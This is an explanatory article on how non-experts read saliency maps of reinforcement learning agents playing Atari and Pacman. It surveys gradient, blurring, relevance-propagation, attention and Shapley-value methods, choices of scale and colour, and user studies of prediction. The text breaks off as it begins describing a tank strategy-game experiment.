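# How non-experts interpret attention saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents

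## What is a saliency map of a reinforcement learning agent?

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a neural network's input. It marks the parts that most affect one of the network's outputs, usually with stronger colour for a larger effect. Computer vision researchers first developed these maps to explain image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "beagle" to a photograph. Others then applied them to agents, programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action. An agent's map changes with every new observation, so viewers usually watch it as a video of the agent at work, overlaid with patches of colour that move, grow and fade.

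Most of the agents in this literature play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image. A viewer who knows nothing about neural networks can see a highlighted ball in a saliency video and conclude that the agent is watching the ball. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on what the network's output means and how the researchers computed the highlighting.

### An agent that plays Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns points for breaking bricks and loses a life for missing the ball. The *state* is what the agent receives at one moment, here the screen. One still image does not show which way the ball is moving, so many Atari agents receive the last four frames together. The *action* is to move the joystick left, move it right or do nothing. After each action the agent receives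 a *reward*, a number that in Atari games is normally the change in score. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often in the form of a probability for every action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and reward so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

Moving the paddle left earns nothing at that instant. The payoff comes later, when the ball meets the paddle, flies up and breaks a brick. Training therefore works with the sum of all future rewards, and it usually shrinks distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of this sum, the return:

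R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today, compared with less than 0.00003 when γ is 0.9. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained agents with different discount factors and found that this changed their saliency maps for Breakout. At 0.9, the maps highlighted mainly the ball. At 0.99, they highlighted both the ball and the number of remaining lives, which affects the outcome only much later. At 0.9999, they highlighted the number of lives.

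Research on these maps often refers to two of the agent's estimates of total future reward. The *Q-value* of an action is the estimate if the agent takes that action now and then follows its policy. The *state value* is the estimate if the agent follows its policy from the present state, so it is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Suppose the ball is falling to the left, and the policy picks "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20% of the time. If the Q-value of "left" is 10 and that of "right" is 5, the state value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

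Some agents, known as deep Q-networks, output one Q-value per action. Others have an actor-critic design with two kinds of output. The actor gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The critic estimates the state value. A saliency map is always computed for one chosen output, and choosing a different output can change the map completely. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives an early example. It describes a network with one stream for the state value and another for the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the average for that state. In a driving game, the network's value map highlighted the road and especially the horizon, where new cars appear. Its advantage map for the same frame highlighted very little, because there was no car in front and the choice of action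 hardly mattered.

### Gradients

The oldest way to make a map comes from calculus. If one pixel became very slightly brighter, how much would the output change? That rate of change is the gradient, and a computer can obtain it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the Q-value near the current state s₀ is roughly a linear function,

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀,

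and the entries of w, one per pixel, form the map. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, applies the same idea to an inner layer of the network and produces a coarser, smoother picture.

Gradient maps take little compute and have an exact mathematical meaning, but they tend to look speckled. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, attribute this to gradients describing small, scattered pixel changes that need not correspond to anything physical and can lead to images no game would produce. Li and colleagues show a frame of Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent moves right. The gradient map roughly shows the region involved, but a reader cannot tell from it which objects mattered. Guo and colleagues left gradient maps out of their analysis because such maps may highlight places with no relevant object.

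### Blurring a patch and measuring the change

Perturbation methods replace the infinitesimal change with a visible one. Damage part of the image, run the network again, and record how far the output moves. The simplest version covers a patch with a grey square, but the square brings its own edges and colour, and the network may respond to those. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch instead. For a location (i, j) they build

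Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a soft round mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance. If the ball is at (i, j), it dissolves into a smudge and the network loses track of its exact position. The earlier frames stay intact. The saliency of the location is then

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

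where I′ is the input with the blurred frame and π stands for the list of logits. In words: take the change in each logit, square it, add up the squares and halve the sum.

The table shows the logits and softmax probabilities of a hypothetical Breakout agent with three actions, for the original frame and two blurred versions of it.

| Blurred region | Logits (left, stay, right) | Probabilities | S |
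|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 63%, 23%, 14% | – |
| Ball | 1.2, 1.4, 0.5 | 37%, 45%, 18% | 0.40 |
| Score display | 1.9, 1.0, 0.5 | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.005 |

For the ball, the changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so S = ½(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40. For the score display, the only change is 0.1, so S = ½(0.01) = 0.005. S is eighty times higher for the ball, and blurring the ball also changes which action the agent prefers.

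A bright patch shows that the agent's output depends on that region, but not in which direction. Squaring removes the sign, so 0.40 could equally mean that the ball had been making the agent less likely to move left. A patch can also be bright even if blurring it leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If a blur raised all three logits by 0.5, S would be 0.375, close to the ball's 0.40, but the probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities because the maps came out sharper.

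The critic's formula is the same, except that it uses a single number instead of the list: S = ½(V(I) − V(I′))². If blurring the ball lowers the estimated state value from 3.0 to 2.4, the ball's value saliency is 0.18. The two maps of one frame can differ greatly, since a region may matter for how well the game is going without affecting the next move.

Each blurred location requires another run of the network, so Greydanus and colleagues computed a score only at every fifth pixel in each direction. On their 80 × 80 input, this takes 256 runs per frame, while scoring every pixel would take 6,400.

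Li and colleagues perturb whole objects. They paint over an object with the background colour and subtract the resulting Q(s, a) from the original value. They do not square the difference, so it is positive for an object that raises the expected reward, such as a pellet, and negative for a threat. The method requires someone to first supply template images that software can use to find the objects.

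Perturbation maps are made by blurring or masking parts of the screen, so they cannot test for something that is not on it. An agent may enter a corridor because it contains no ghost, and *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) points out that perturbation maps cannot reveal decisions of this kind.

### Sharing the output backwards

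Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. It treats the Q-value of the chosen action as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further down. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes repeating this redistribution until it reaches the pixels. The relevance in each layer adds up to the original output.

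The method does not specify how to divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs, and different rules give different maps. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) describes two rules, both based on each input's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by the connection weight. The *z⁺ rule* ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones. The *argmax rule* gives all the relevance to the largest contributor. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. The inputs receive 4.5, 1.5 and 0 under the z⁺ rule, and 6, 0 and 0 under the argmax rule. Huber and colleagues apply argmax between the convolutional layers, which process the image, and z⁺ for the later layers and the last step down to the pixels.

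Huber and colleagues show both maps for one frame of Pacman. The z⁺ map highlights a huge area that includes nearly every object in the maze, while the argmax map concentrates on the player's surroundings. They designed the argmax rule to have this effect, arguing that the fuller map distracts from the areas that influenced the decision most. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that the map's designer partly determines how widely the colour spreads. A viewer who counted the highlighted objects would describe the agent quite differently depending on the map, even though the agent and the frame are the same in both.

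### Attention layers inside the network

Gradients, blurring and LRP all examine an agent after training. The alternative is to build the map into the agent. Mott and colleagues did this for Atari games with an attention layer, which weights different parts of the image before the rest of the network can use them.

1. A vision network turns the frame into a coarse grid, with two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", at each position. (This "value" has nothing to do with the state value.)
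2. The part of the agent that carries memory from the previous step issues a "query", another list of numbers.
3. The layer compares the query with every key. A softmax turns the results into weights that are positive and add up to 1 over the whole grid.
4. The layer multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds everything up. This sum, the "answer", goes on to the part that chooses the action.

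The agent of Mott and colleagues has four such queries and therefore four maps per frame. Visual information reaches the decision only through these sums, so a position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. This is a firmer guarantee than the other methods offer, but Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". One reason is that the first step mixes information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames into each grid position, so a bright square does not show exactly what information the agent took from it. The maps also do not show how later layers used the sums.

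Software has to stretch the coarse grid to the size of the frame, which can also put highlights beside the objects they belong to. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), Pham and Cangelosi derived the size of this displacement and proposed a network whose first layers keep the mask aligned by dividing the image into tiles that do not overlap. They tested it on 57 Atari games. Guo and colleagues note that any built-in layer requires changing and retraining the network, so it cannot explain an agent that already exists.

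### Where the methods stand

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and lists 32 works on saliency maps. Fifteen of them use attention mechanisms, ten use perturbation and seven use gradients. Other papers group the methods differently. Saulières classifies the 2019 paper that introduced the argmax rule, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), under attention, whereas *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) treats LRP as a separate category from gradients and perturbation. Beylier, Selder and colleagues prefer LRP because its maps are sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. They also repeat their main results with the other methods, since different methods can produce different heatmaps for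 the same agent.

When two maps disagree, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that a deep network comes with no independent record of why it produced an output, so a map may be convincing and false "with no way to tell". They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradient methods can analyse and whose every mechanism is known. So far they have used it for a qualitative study of gradients in the console, not in a trained agent. Some tests can partly check whether a map reflects anything the network learned, and some popular methods do badly on them.

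### From numbers to colours

Each of these methods produces a grid of numbers. Turning the grid into something a person can watch takes several more decisions, which papers often mention only briefly.

The scale affects how a saliency map looks. Huber and colleagues stretch the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. In the Breakout example, the ball's 0.40 becomes 1, which is full brightness, and the score display's 0.005 becomes 0.0125, which is invisible. In a quiet frame where nothing affects the output much, the score display could have the largest value while still at 0.005. It would then become 1 and look as bright as the ball did. A viewer comparing the two frames would think the score display had become important, although its measured effect had not changed. Huber and colleagues reduce this problem slightly by scaling the four frames of each state together.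 Guo and colleagues instead divide by the total, so that each map sums to 1. Ten equally salient patches then get 0.1 each, whereas the first method would show all ten at full brightness.

The Pacman agents of Huber and colleagues choose a new action only every fourth frame and repeat it in between. Showing a separate map for every frame made the video flicker, and people in pilot studies complained. The published videos therefore show the true map on every fourth frame and blend gradually from one to the next. This makes the video easier to watch, but three quarters of the maps are interpolated, so a region can seem to fade in slowly when its measured value jumped.

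Papers also differ in how they colour the map. Greydanus and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the game screen and add it to one of the red, green and blue channels, using blue for the policy and red for the state value. For three games with blue backgrounds, they switched the policy map to green because the blue was hard to see. Huber and colleagues used green throughout and excluded colour-blind volunteers. Because the map is added to the colours already on the screen, the same saliency value looks different on a black background than on a pale one. Built-in attention maps usually show weight through brightness instead. Pham and Cangelosi darken the game frame and lay the mask over it, which leaves low-weight regions dark and may hide objects the viewer needs to see to judge the agent's play.

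The evidence that such choices alter people's judgements comes mainly from image classifiers. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people saliency maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and asked whether the map matched an object in the picture. The form of display and the distribution of values both significantly affected the answers. People saw a match more readily when the map's values were nearly all-or-nothing, and they were more forgiving of maps that extended beyond the object than of maps that covered too little of it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the quality or visualisation of the map influenced performance in 13.2% of them. That share probably understates how often the display matters, because only studies that compare several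 displays can detect its influence.

### Three things called "attention"

Papers and captions routinely describe a highlighted region as one that the agent "attends to". The word covers three different quantities.

In this literature, human attention mostly means gaze. Eye trackers record where players look, and a heatmap of their fixations is similar enough to a saliency map that the two can be compared. People can look at only one place at a time (overt attention), but they can keep other things in mind without looking at them (covert attention). Guo and colleagues found that expert players rarely looked at objects that matter only in the long run, and they suggest that players remember these objects and check them occasionally.

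An attention layer computes weights that add up to 1, so more weight in one place means less elsewhere. The weights control how much information passes through, and they exist only in networks that contain such a layer.

The third quantity is measured sensitivity, which is what blurring and gradients produce. It only loosely resembles attention, although Guo and colleagues remark that researchers often treat this kind of saliency map as the agent's attention map. Sensitivity has no fixed total to divide among parts of the screen, so every patch can score high at once, or none can. The network also receives all the pixels at every step, so there is no act of looking for the map to record. Guo and colleagues measured how well sensitivity matches human gaze in six Atari games, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The maps of untrained networks already correlated with gaze at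 0.17. Training raised the figure to 0.32, so the maps became more like human gaze but still mostly differed from it.

A viewer who hears "attention" will think of the first meaning, because it is the only one people know from experience. They associate it with concentration, distraction and alertness, but the formula for S implies none of these.

### Who the non-experts are

A non-expert is a viewer without training in AI, though they may know the task extremely well. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) presents saliency maps for an agent that steers an aircraft around a restricted zone to a target. The maps show the saliency of named quantities, such as the aircraft's coordinates, rather than pixels. In the last phase of the flight, the target dominates, which the paper takes as a sign that the agent's focus has shifted entirely to the goal.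 A controller could judge the route better than most AI researchers, but would still need to know what "dominates" means before accepting that interpretation.

Researchers have presented saliency maps as useful to non-experts from early on. Greydanus and colleagues criticised older tools, such as plots of a network's internal states, for requiring specialist knowledge. They offered saliency videos as something untrained people could use, and supported this with a survey of 31 students. Huber and colleagues consider a driver who must anticipate when an autonomous car will hand back control, and a clinician who must decide whether a recommended treatment suits the patient. Both will act on their understanding of the agent, so if they misread a map, they may rely on the agent in a situation it cannot handle, or overrule it when it is right.

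Researchers seldom check which of these happens. Saulières checked 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents for user studies of any kind and found them in 55. For the other 183, the only people known to have interpreted the explanations are the specialists who designed them.

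## Why is an agent's map harder to read than an image classifier's?

An image classifier labels one picture at a time, and the label has no effect on the next picture. If the label is "train" and the saliency map highlights the rails, a viewer can conclude that the rails supported the label. An agent's output changes what it sees next, and Huber and colleagues argue that this makes its maps harder to interpret. Besides identifying the objects that contributed to the output, as with a classifier, the viewer has to work out how the highlighted regions affect the agent's decisions over many steps.

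They made this argument after their user study, partly to explain why some viewers in the pilot had taken widely spread attention as a sign of skill. The study could not test it because it included no classifier maps.

### From a highlight to a conclusion

Suppose a ghost lights up in Pacman. To get from there to a conclusion about how the agent plays, a viewer needs to know four things:

1. which output the map explains, usually an action or the state value;
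2. whether the ghost raises or lowers that output;
3. which action the agent takes as a result;
4. what that action leads to.

Someone reading a classifier's map rarely has to think about the output, because it is the label printed next to the picture. They also have no later consequences to trace.

An agent's saliency maps can highlight the same object for different reasons within a second or two. In an example from Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues describe how the actor's map highlighted one alien while the agent was choosing a target. Once the agent had fired, the critic's map highlighted the target because a reward was coming. A viewer who mistook the second highlight for part of a decision would think the agent was still aiming.

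Knowing which action the agent chose does not always help a reader interpret the map. Huber and colleagues computed their maps for the chosen action, but they report that the maps barely differ between actions. A highlighted ghost on such a map is therefore poor evidence of why the agent went left rather than right.

The direction of the effect is also hard to recover, because the blurring method squares the effect and so discards its sign. Huber and colleagues keep only positive contributions, so a highlight should count as evidence for the chosen action. Even then, a ghost can be evidence for moving right either because it is edible and on the right or because it is dangerous and on the left.

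### Prey or threat

Pacman's scoring shows how much depends on later steps. An ordinary pellet earns 10 points. A power pill earns 50 and turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the first blue ghost that Pacman then eats earns 200. Take a hypothetical agent with a discount factor of 0.9, standing between a pellet that it can eat now and a blue ghost that it can catch in five steps. The pellet is worth 10. The ghost is worth

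200 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 118.

Even a row of six pellets, eaten one per step starting now, is worth only about 47. A single pellet becomes the better choice only when the ghost is at least 29 steps away. An agent that turns away from the pellet appears to waste points, and it does earn less for five steps.

A map of this agent's state value can show prey and a threat as equally bright. If the rest of the maze is worth 200 and the blue ghost brings the total to 318, blurring the ghost lowers the estimate by 118, and the ghost's saliency is ½ × 118² = 6,962. An ordinary ghost that is closing in can have the same saliency. Being caught deducts no points in the normal scoring, but it cuts off future reward. If that danger lowers the estimate from 200 to 82, blurring the ghost raises it by 118, and the saliency is again 6,962.

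Here a viewer can look at the ghost's colour, but that only shows what the ghost is worth under the game's rules, which may differ from what it is worth to the agent. Huber and colleagues trained one agent with rewards only for power pills, so a blue ghost was worth nothing to it. A viewer who relies on the rules will tend to be right only about agents that have learned the game well.

The 118 points also depend on decisions the agent has not made yet. It has to keep chasing the ghost, reach it before the power pill wears off, and avoid the other ghosts. The state value already takes these decisions into account. A map of the current frame shows that the ghost matters to the estimate, but not the sequence of moves the estimate depends on.

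Real maps sometimes highlight things that affect the game only later. Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and breaks many of them quickly. Greydanus and colleagues show a frame in which the value map is fairly inactive. Twenty frames later it highlights the far left of the wall, and it keeps doing so for the next 70 frames. Those bricks look no different from the rest to a viewer who has never heard of tunnelling.

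### A winning shot with the ball unlit

The obvious interpretation of a map fails for the Pong agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues. Pong is a simple form of table tennis with one paddle on each side of the screen. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching only the game, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

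They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. As the ball approached and the agent moved its paddle into position, the map highlighted little except the paddle; even the ball was faint. After the shot, the highlighting centred on the ball.

Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically. An agent that has learned a precise series of moves therefore hardly needs to check the ball in each frame, but its own paddle must be in the right place. Once the ball has left the paddle, neither player can change the result, so the paddles' positions no longer matter. The researchers conclude that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and would not be robust.

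A newcomer could easily conclude something else from the same frames, for example that an agent that ignores the ball is playing badly or winning by luck. To reach the researchers' conclusion, a viewer has to know that the opponent is predictable and that an agent can learn to exploit this over a whole rally.

The map is also hard to interpret because this agent has a memory that carries information from one frame to the next, while the method blurs only the current frame. A dark ball therefore means that the ball's position in this frame adds little to what the network already has. This would be true whether the agent had memorised a routine or had tracked the ball in earlier frames and could extrapolate its path. Changing how the opponent moves would help to distinguish these cases, because a memorised routine should then fail.

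### Action, prediction and performance

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, put the difficulty into mathematical form. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features, the separate quantities that make up a state, such as a coordinate or the content of one square on a board. The share of feature i is

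φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of the other features, and v(C) is the quantity of interest when only the features in C are known. In other words, reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how much v changes when feature i appears, and average over all possible orders. The result has a sign, so a feature can raise or lower the quantity.

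For a classifier, v is the score of a label. For an agent there are several candidates. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes a given action.
- **Prediction** is the estimate of future reward.
- **Outcome**, which the 2023 paper calls performance, is the reward that the agent can expect to collect if it has to act in this state without the missing features and then continues as usual.

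The simplest example is a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows both and reaches its destination. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would have led to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map.

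The arrow and the distance receive equal credit in this example because either one is enough to identify the junction. The table gives the Shapley value of each.

| Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Actual return | 0 | +2.5 |

The 2.5 is the average of what the arrow adds when it is revealed first and when it is revealed second. Without the arrow or the distance, the car turns the right way half the time and can expect 4 points. With either one, it always turns correctly and gets 9. The arrow therefore adds 5 points if revealed first and nothing if revealed second.

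At the first junction, the same arrow makes the right turn more likely, lowers the predicted return because it shows that the car is still far from its destination, and has no effect on the actual return. A viewer who saw only that the arrow was important could draw any of these conclusions, and would probably assume that the car needs the arrow to do well.

Beechey and colleagues give an opposite example from noughts and crosses, in which an agent playing perfectly against a perfect opponent must block a line or lose. Explaining the agent's performance gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, as expected. Explaining its state value gives zero to every square, because perfect play always ends in a draw and so the predicted return never changes. A map of this value would be blank even though a wrong move would lose the game.

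The blurring maps correspond to the first two rows of the table. The actor's map shows which parts of the input affect the agent's behaviour, and the critic's map shows which parts affect its prediction. Neither shows which parts affect performance, because the method only records how the output changes and doesn't let the agent continue playing with the blurred input.

Explaining an agent's long-run outcomes takes a lot of computation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard shortcuts for Shapley values were designed mainly for single-step predictions, whereas an agent's return builds up over a possibly endless series of decisions. Exact outcome explanations require a separate calculation for every combination of a state and a set of known features. The 4 × 4 Minesweeper board in the framework paper has 16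 squares and about 175,000 states, so it would need roughly 11 billion calculations. Beechey and Şimşek instead train neural networks to approximate the answers. Their work supports Huber and colleagues' argument, since the many-step effects that a viewer has to infer are also the hardest to compute.

Shapley values are not easy to interpret either. They depend on an assumption about how the agent would act without a feature. In the car example, Beechey and colleagues average over the states that fit the known information, so the distance receives credit even if the car only reads the arrow. The researchers also warn that the values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning and that people are likely to read too much into them, and they call for user studies. They report that in their 2023 paper they mistakenly swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi game and then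 interpreted the swapped numbers.

### What a sign adds

A signed map of the state value uses one colour for regions that raise the estimate and another for regions that lower it. In the Pacman example, the blue ghost would appear as +118 and the ordinary ghost as −118, so a viewer could tell whether the agent's network treats each ghost as good or bad. The signed map therefore supplies the one item that squaring removes from the four things a viewer needs to know.

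The sign can still surprise people. Beechey and colleagues analyse a small version of Mastermind in which the agent has to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue makes the agent's next guess more likely and improves its actual return, so the clue counts as positive for both. It counts as strongly negative for the predicted return, because two codes remain possible, while a clue of zero would have left only one. A viewer who saw only the negative colour might think that this useful clue had harmed the agent.

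Signs are also unreliable when objects always appear together. If two such objects jointly add 6 points to the state value, a network can fit its training data equally well by assigning them 3 each or 8 and −2, and the −2 makes a harmless object look dangerous.

The sign of a value also doesn't show how the agent will respond. An ordinary ghost with a value of −118 could lead the agent to flee left, flee right or head for a power pill. In Beechey and colleagues' Minesweeper example, the outcome explanation gave negative values to unopened squares with mines under them. A natural reading is that these squares lower the return because they make the agent more likely to open them. To check this, the researchers had to compute a second set of Shapley values for the probability of opening each square. The results supported this reading, but the researchers note that the first explanation did not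 guarantee it.

### Are classifier maps easy to read?

Huber and colleagues' argument depends on classifier maps being fairly intuitive. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested a similar claim with 64 participants. All had a technical background, but the researchers did not control for knowledge of machine learning. They asked participants to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's answers to them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 examples, but not for the new photograph.

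Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Guessing would give about 50%. Across all groups, accuracy was 79.4% when the network had correctly found the animal, but worse than guessing when it had made a mistake. The paper's results section gives accuracy as 46.9% for animals the network wrongly reported and 36.7% for animals it missed, while the conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8%. People expected the network to be right about two thirds of the time, but it was right on only 43% of the photographs chosen for the test.

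The maps did direct people to parts of the picture. The researchers asked participants which features the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, and general properties, such as colour or image quality. With maps, 83.9% of the features people named were of the first kind, compared with 54.6% without. So Huber and colleagues are right that a classifier's map makes it easy to identify the objects involved. Using that knowledge on a new picture is much harder. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map does not show how far the score would fall if a feature were missing, or how features interact.

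The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that saliency maps for classifiers sometimes improve people's performance, but often make no difference or even make it worse. It attributes the poor results partly to the maps showing where a network is attending but not what it does with the information.

Reading an image classifier's map is already difficult, and reading an agent's map adds further steps in which errors could accumulate. If a viewer predicted each of five successive decisions with 60.7% accuracy, and the errors were independent, they would get the whole sequence right about 8% of the time. Real viewers would probably do better because an agent's successive moves are usually related, but an early mistake can also leave them imagining a situation that the agent never reaches.

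It is less certain whether the extra steps explain the weak results with agents. Huber and colleagues found no significant benefit from their maps, but they showed the maps in videos, and they suggest that the video format itself makes the highlighting hard to follow. Alqaraawi and colleagues used still images and a different task. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to show the same people both kinds of map in the same format.

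### What people infer without a map

Viewers also bring their own ideas about why an agent acts as it does. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied these ideas by showing people videos of learning agents without saliency maps. In the first study, nine people thought aloud while an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. In the second, 34 people recruited online received a short introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of the rewards, and watched clips from the early, middle and late training of two simulated robots, one that cleaned a room and one that pushed a box of medicine across a table.

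The observers' ratings of how much each robot had learned rose over time and roughly followed the actual learning curves, including which robot was ahead at each stage. Their explanations were about goals, knowledge, decision making and ways of learning, and many resembled explanations of a person. One observer of the frozen lake thought the agent had memorised which tiles to avoid. Another inferred that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. Only eight of the 1,105 statements coded in the second study explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning as the mechanism.

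The wording of the questions probably encouraged some of this. The first study asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". The second dropped that phrase but asked directly about the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, which may be why the same four themes came up again. The individual answers are more informative, because the questions didn't suggest safety or a memory for particular tiles.

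People who explain behaviour in terms of goals can fit a highlight into that explanation without working through its later effects. If the agent moves towards a highlighted ghost, they can conclude that it wants the ghost. A participant in the study by Huber and colleagues described one agent this way: "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" This is a reasonable summary of an agent that has learned to eat blue ghosts. It would be wrong for an agent that was heading for a power pill behind the ghosts, and the two agents could look the same for several seconds.

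## Do the maps help people describe and predict an agent's behaviour?

A person's *mental model* of an agent is their understanding of how it works. Researchers test it by asking the person to describe the agent's strategy or to predict its next action. Prediction is usually harder. Someone can know that a Pacman agent tends to chase blue ghosts without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction. Two experiments from 2018 tested whether saliency maps help with these tasks.

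### Matching maps to game clips

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Li and colleagues' object saliency maps, in which each object's shade shows how much that object raises or lowers the Q-value. The researchers recruited 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh and do not report whether any had AI training.

In the matching task, participants twice watched a five-second clip of Pacman that ended just after an important turn. They then saw three saliency maps, from before, during and after a turn, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from a different clip in which Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not answer from its location alone.

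Participants were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They improved with practice, from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, or about one more correct answer in ten. (The paper's p-value for this improvement, 0.04, does not fit its t statistic, which implies about 0.004, but the improvement is significant either way.)

The paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.81, but this figure describes the whole group and isn't directly comparable with the 61%. The researchers calculated it from the percentage of participants who answered "match" in each trial. An area of 0.81 means that a randomly chosen true pair received more "match" answers than a randomly chosen false pair 81% of the time. Pooling 40 answers cancels out many individual mistakes, so the group can separate the two kinds of trial fairly well even though each member is often wrong.

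Iyer and colleagues say people must be able to match maps to clips before they can use the maps as explanations. This is a modest requirement, because the maps show objects in their places on the screen. A participant could match a map to a clip by remembering where the ghosts were, without understanding the shading.

### Predicting Pacman's next turn

The prediction task required more understanding. Participants watched a clip that stopped just before Pacman had to choose a direction. Half of them then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the three corresponding saliency maps. All participants predicted Pacman's next move, circled the objects they thought had influenced it and explained their choice.

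Over ten trials, the group with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5%, not a significant difference. Iyer and colleagues conclude that both displays are useful. The maps lacked the walls of the maze and did not clearly identify the objects, so their shading may have made up for the missing context. But everyone had just watched the clip, and no group made predictions from the clip alone, so the study can't rule out that neither display helped.

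The averages hide differences between tests. The group with screenshots did better on test 2 (p = 0.027), while the group with maps did better on test 3 (p = 0.007) and test 9 (p = 0.025). In test 9, Pacman was moving down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue towards some pellets. Of the participants with screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry. Of those with maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down, and most of their explanations were about the dark pellets on the map.

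A viewer who knows the game expects a player to want the cherry. The map showed that this agent's Q-value depended more on the pellets, which corrected an assumption that the screenshots encouraged. This suggests that maps help most when an agent's priorities differ from the viewer's. The evidence for any single trial is weak, because none of the three has a p-value below 0.005, the threshold under a standard correction for ten comparisons. The evidence that the better display varied from trial to trial is stronger (p = 0.005).

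### A strategy game with 14 decisions

The second experiment was larger and used only non-experts. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) reported it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, and a longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added measurements of workload and an analysis of how people made their predictions. The 124 participants were from Oregon State University, and none were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. About half were studying engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

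Commercial strategy games offer so many possible actions that two viewers may notice different events, so the researchers built a small game with one decision at a time. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, each containing an object such as a fort, a town or another tank. Black objects are enemies and white ones are friends. At each decision, the agent must attack one of the four objects. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or its friends lose health. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. When it dies, its score is final and a new game begins.

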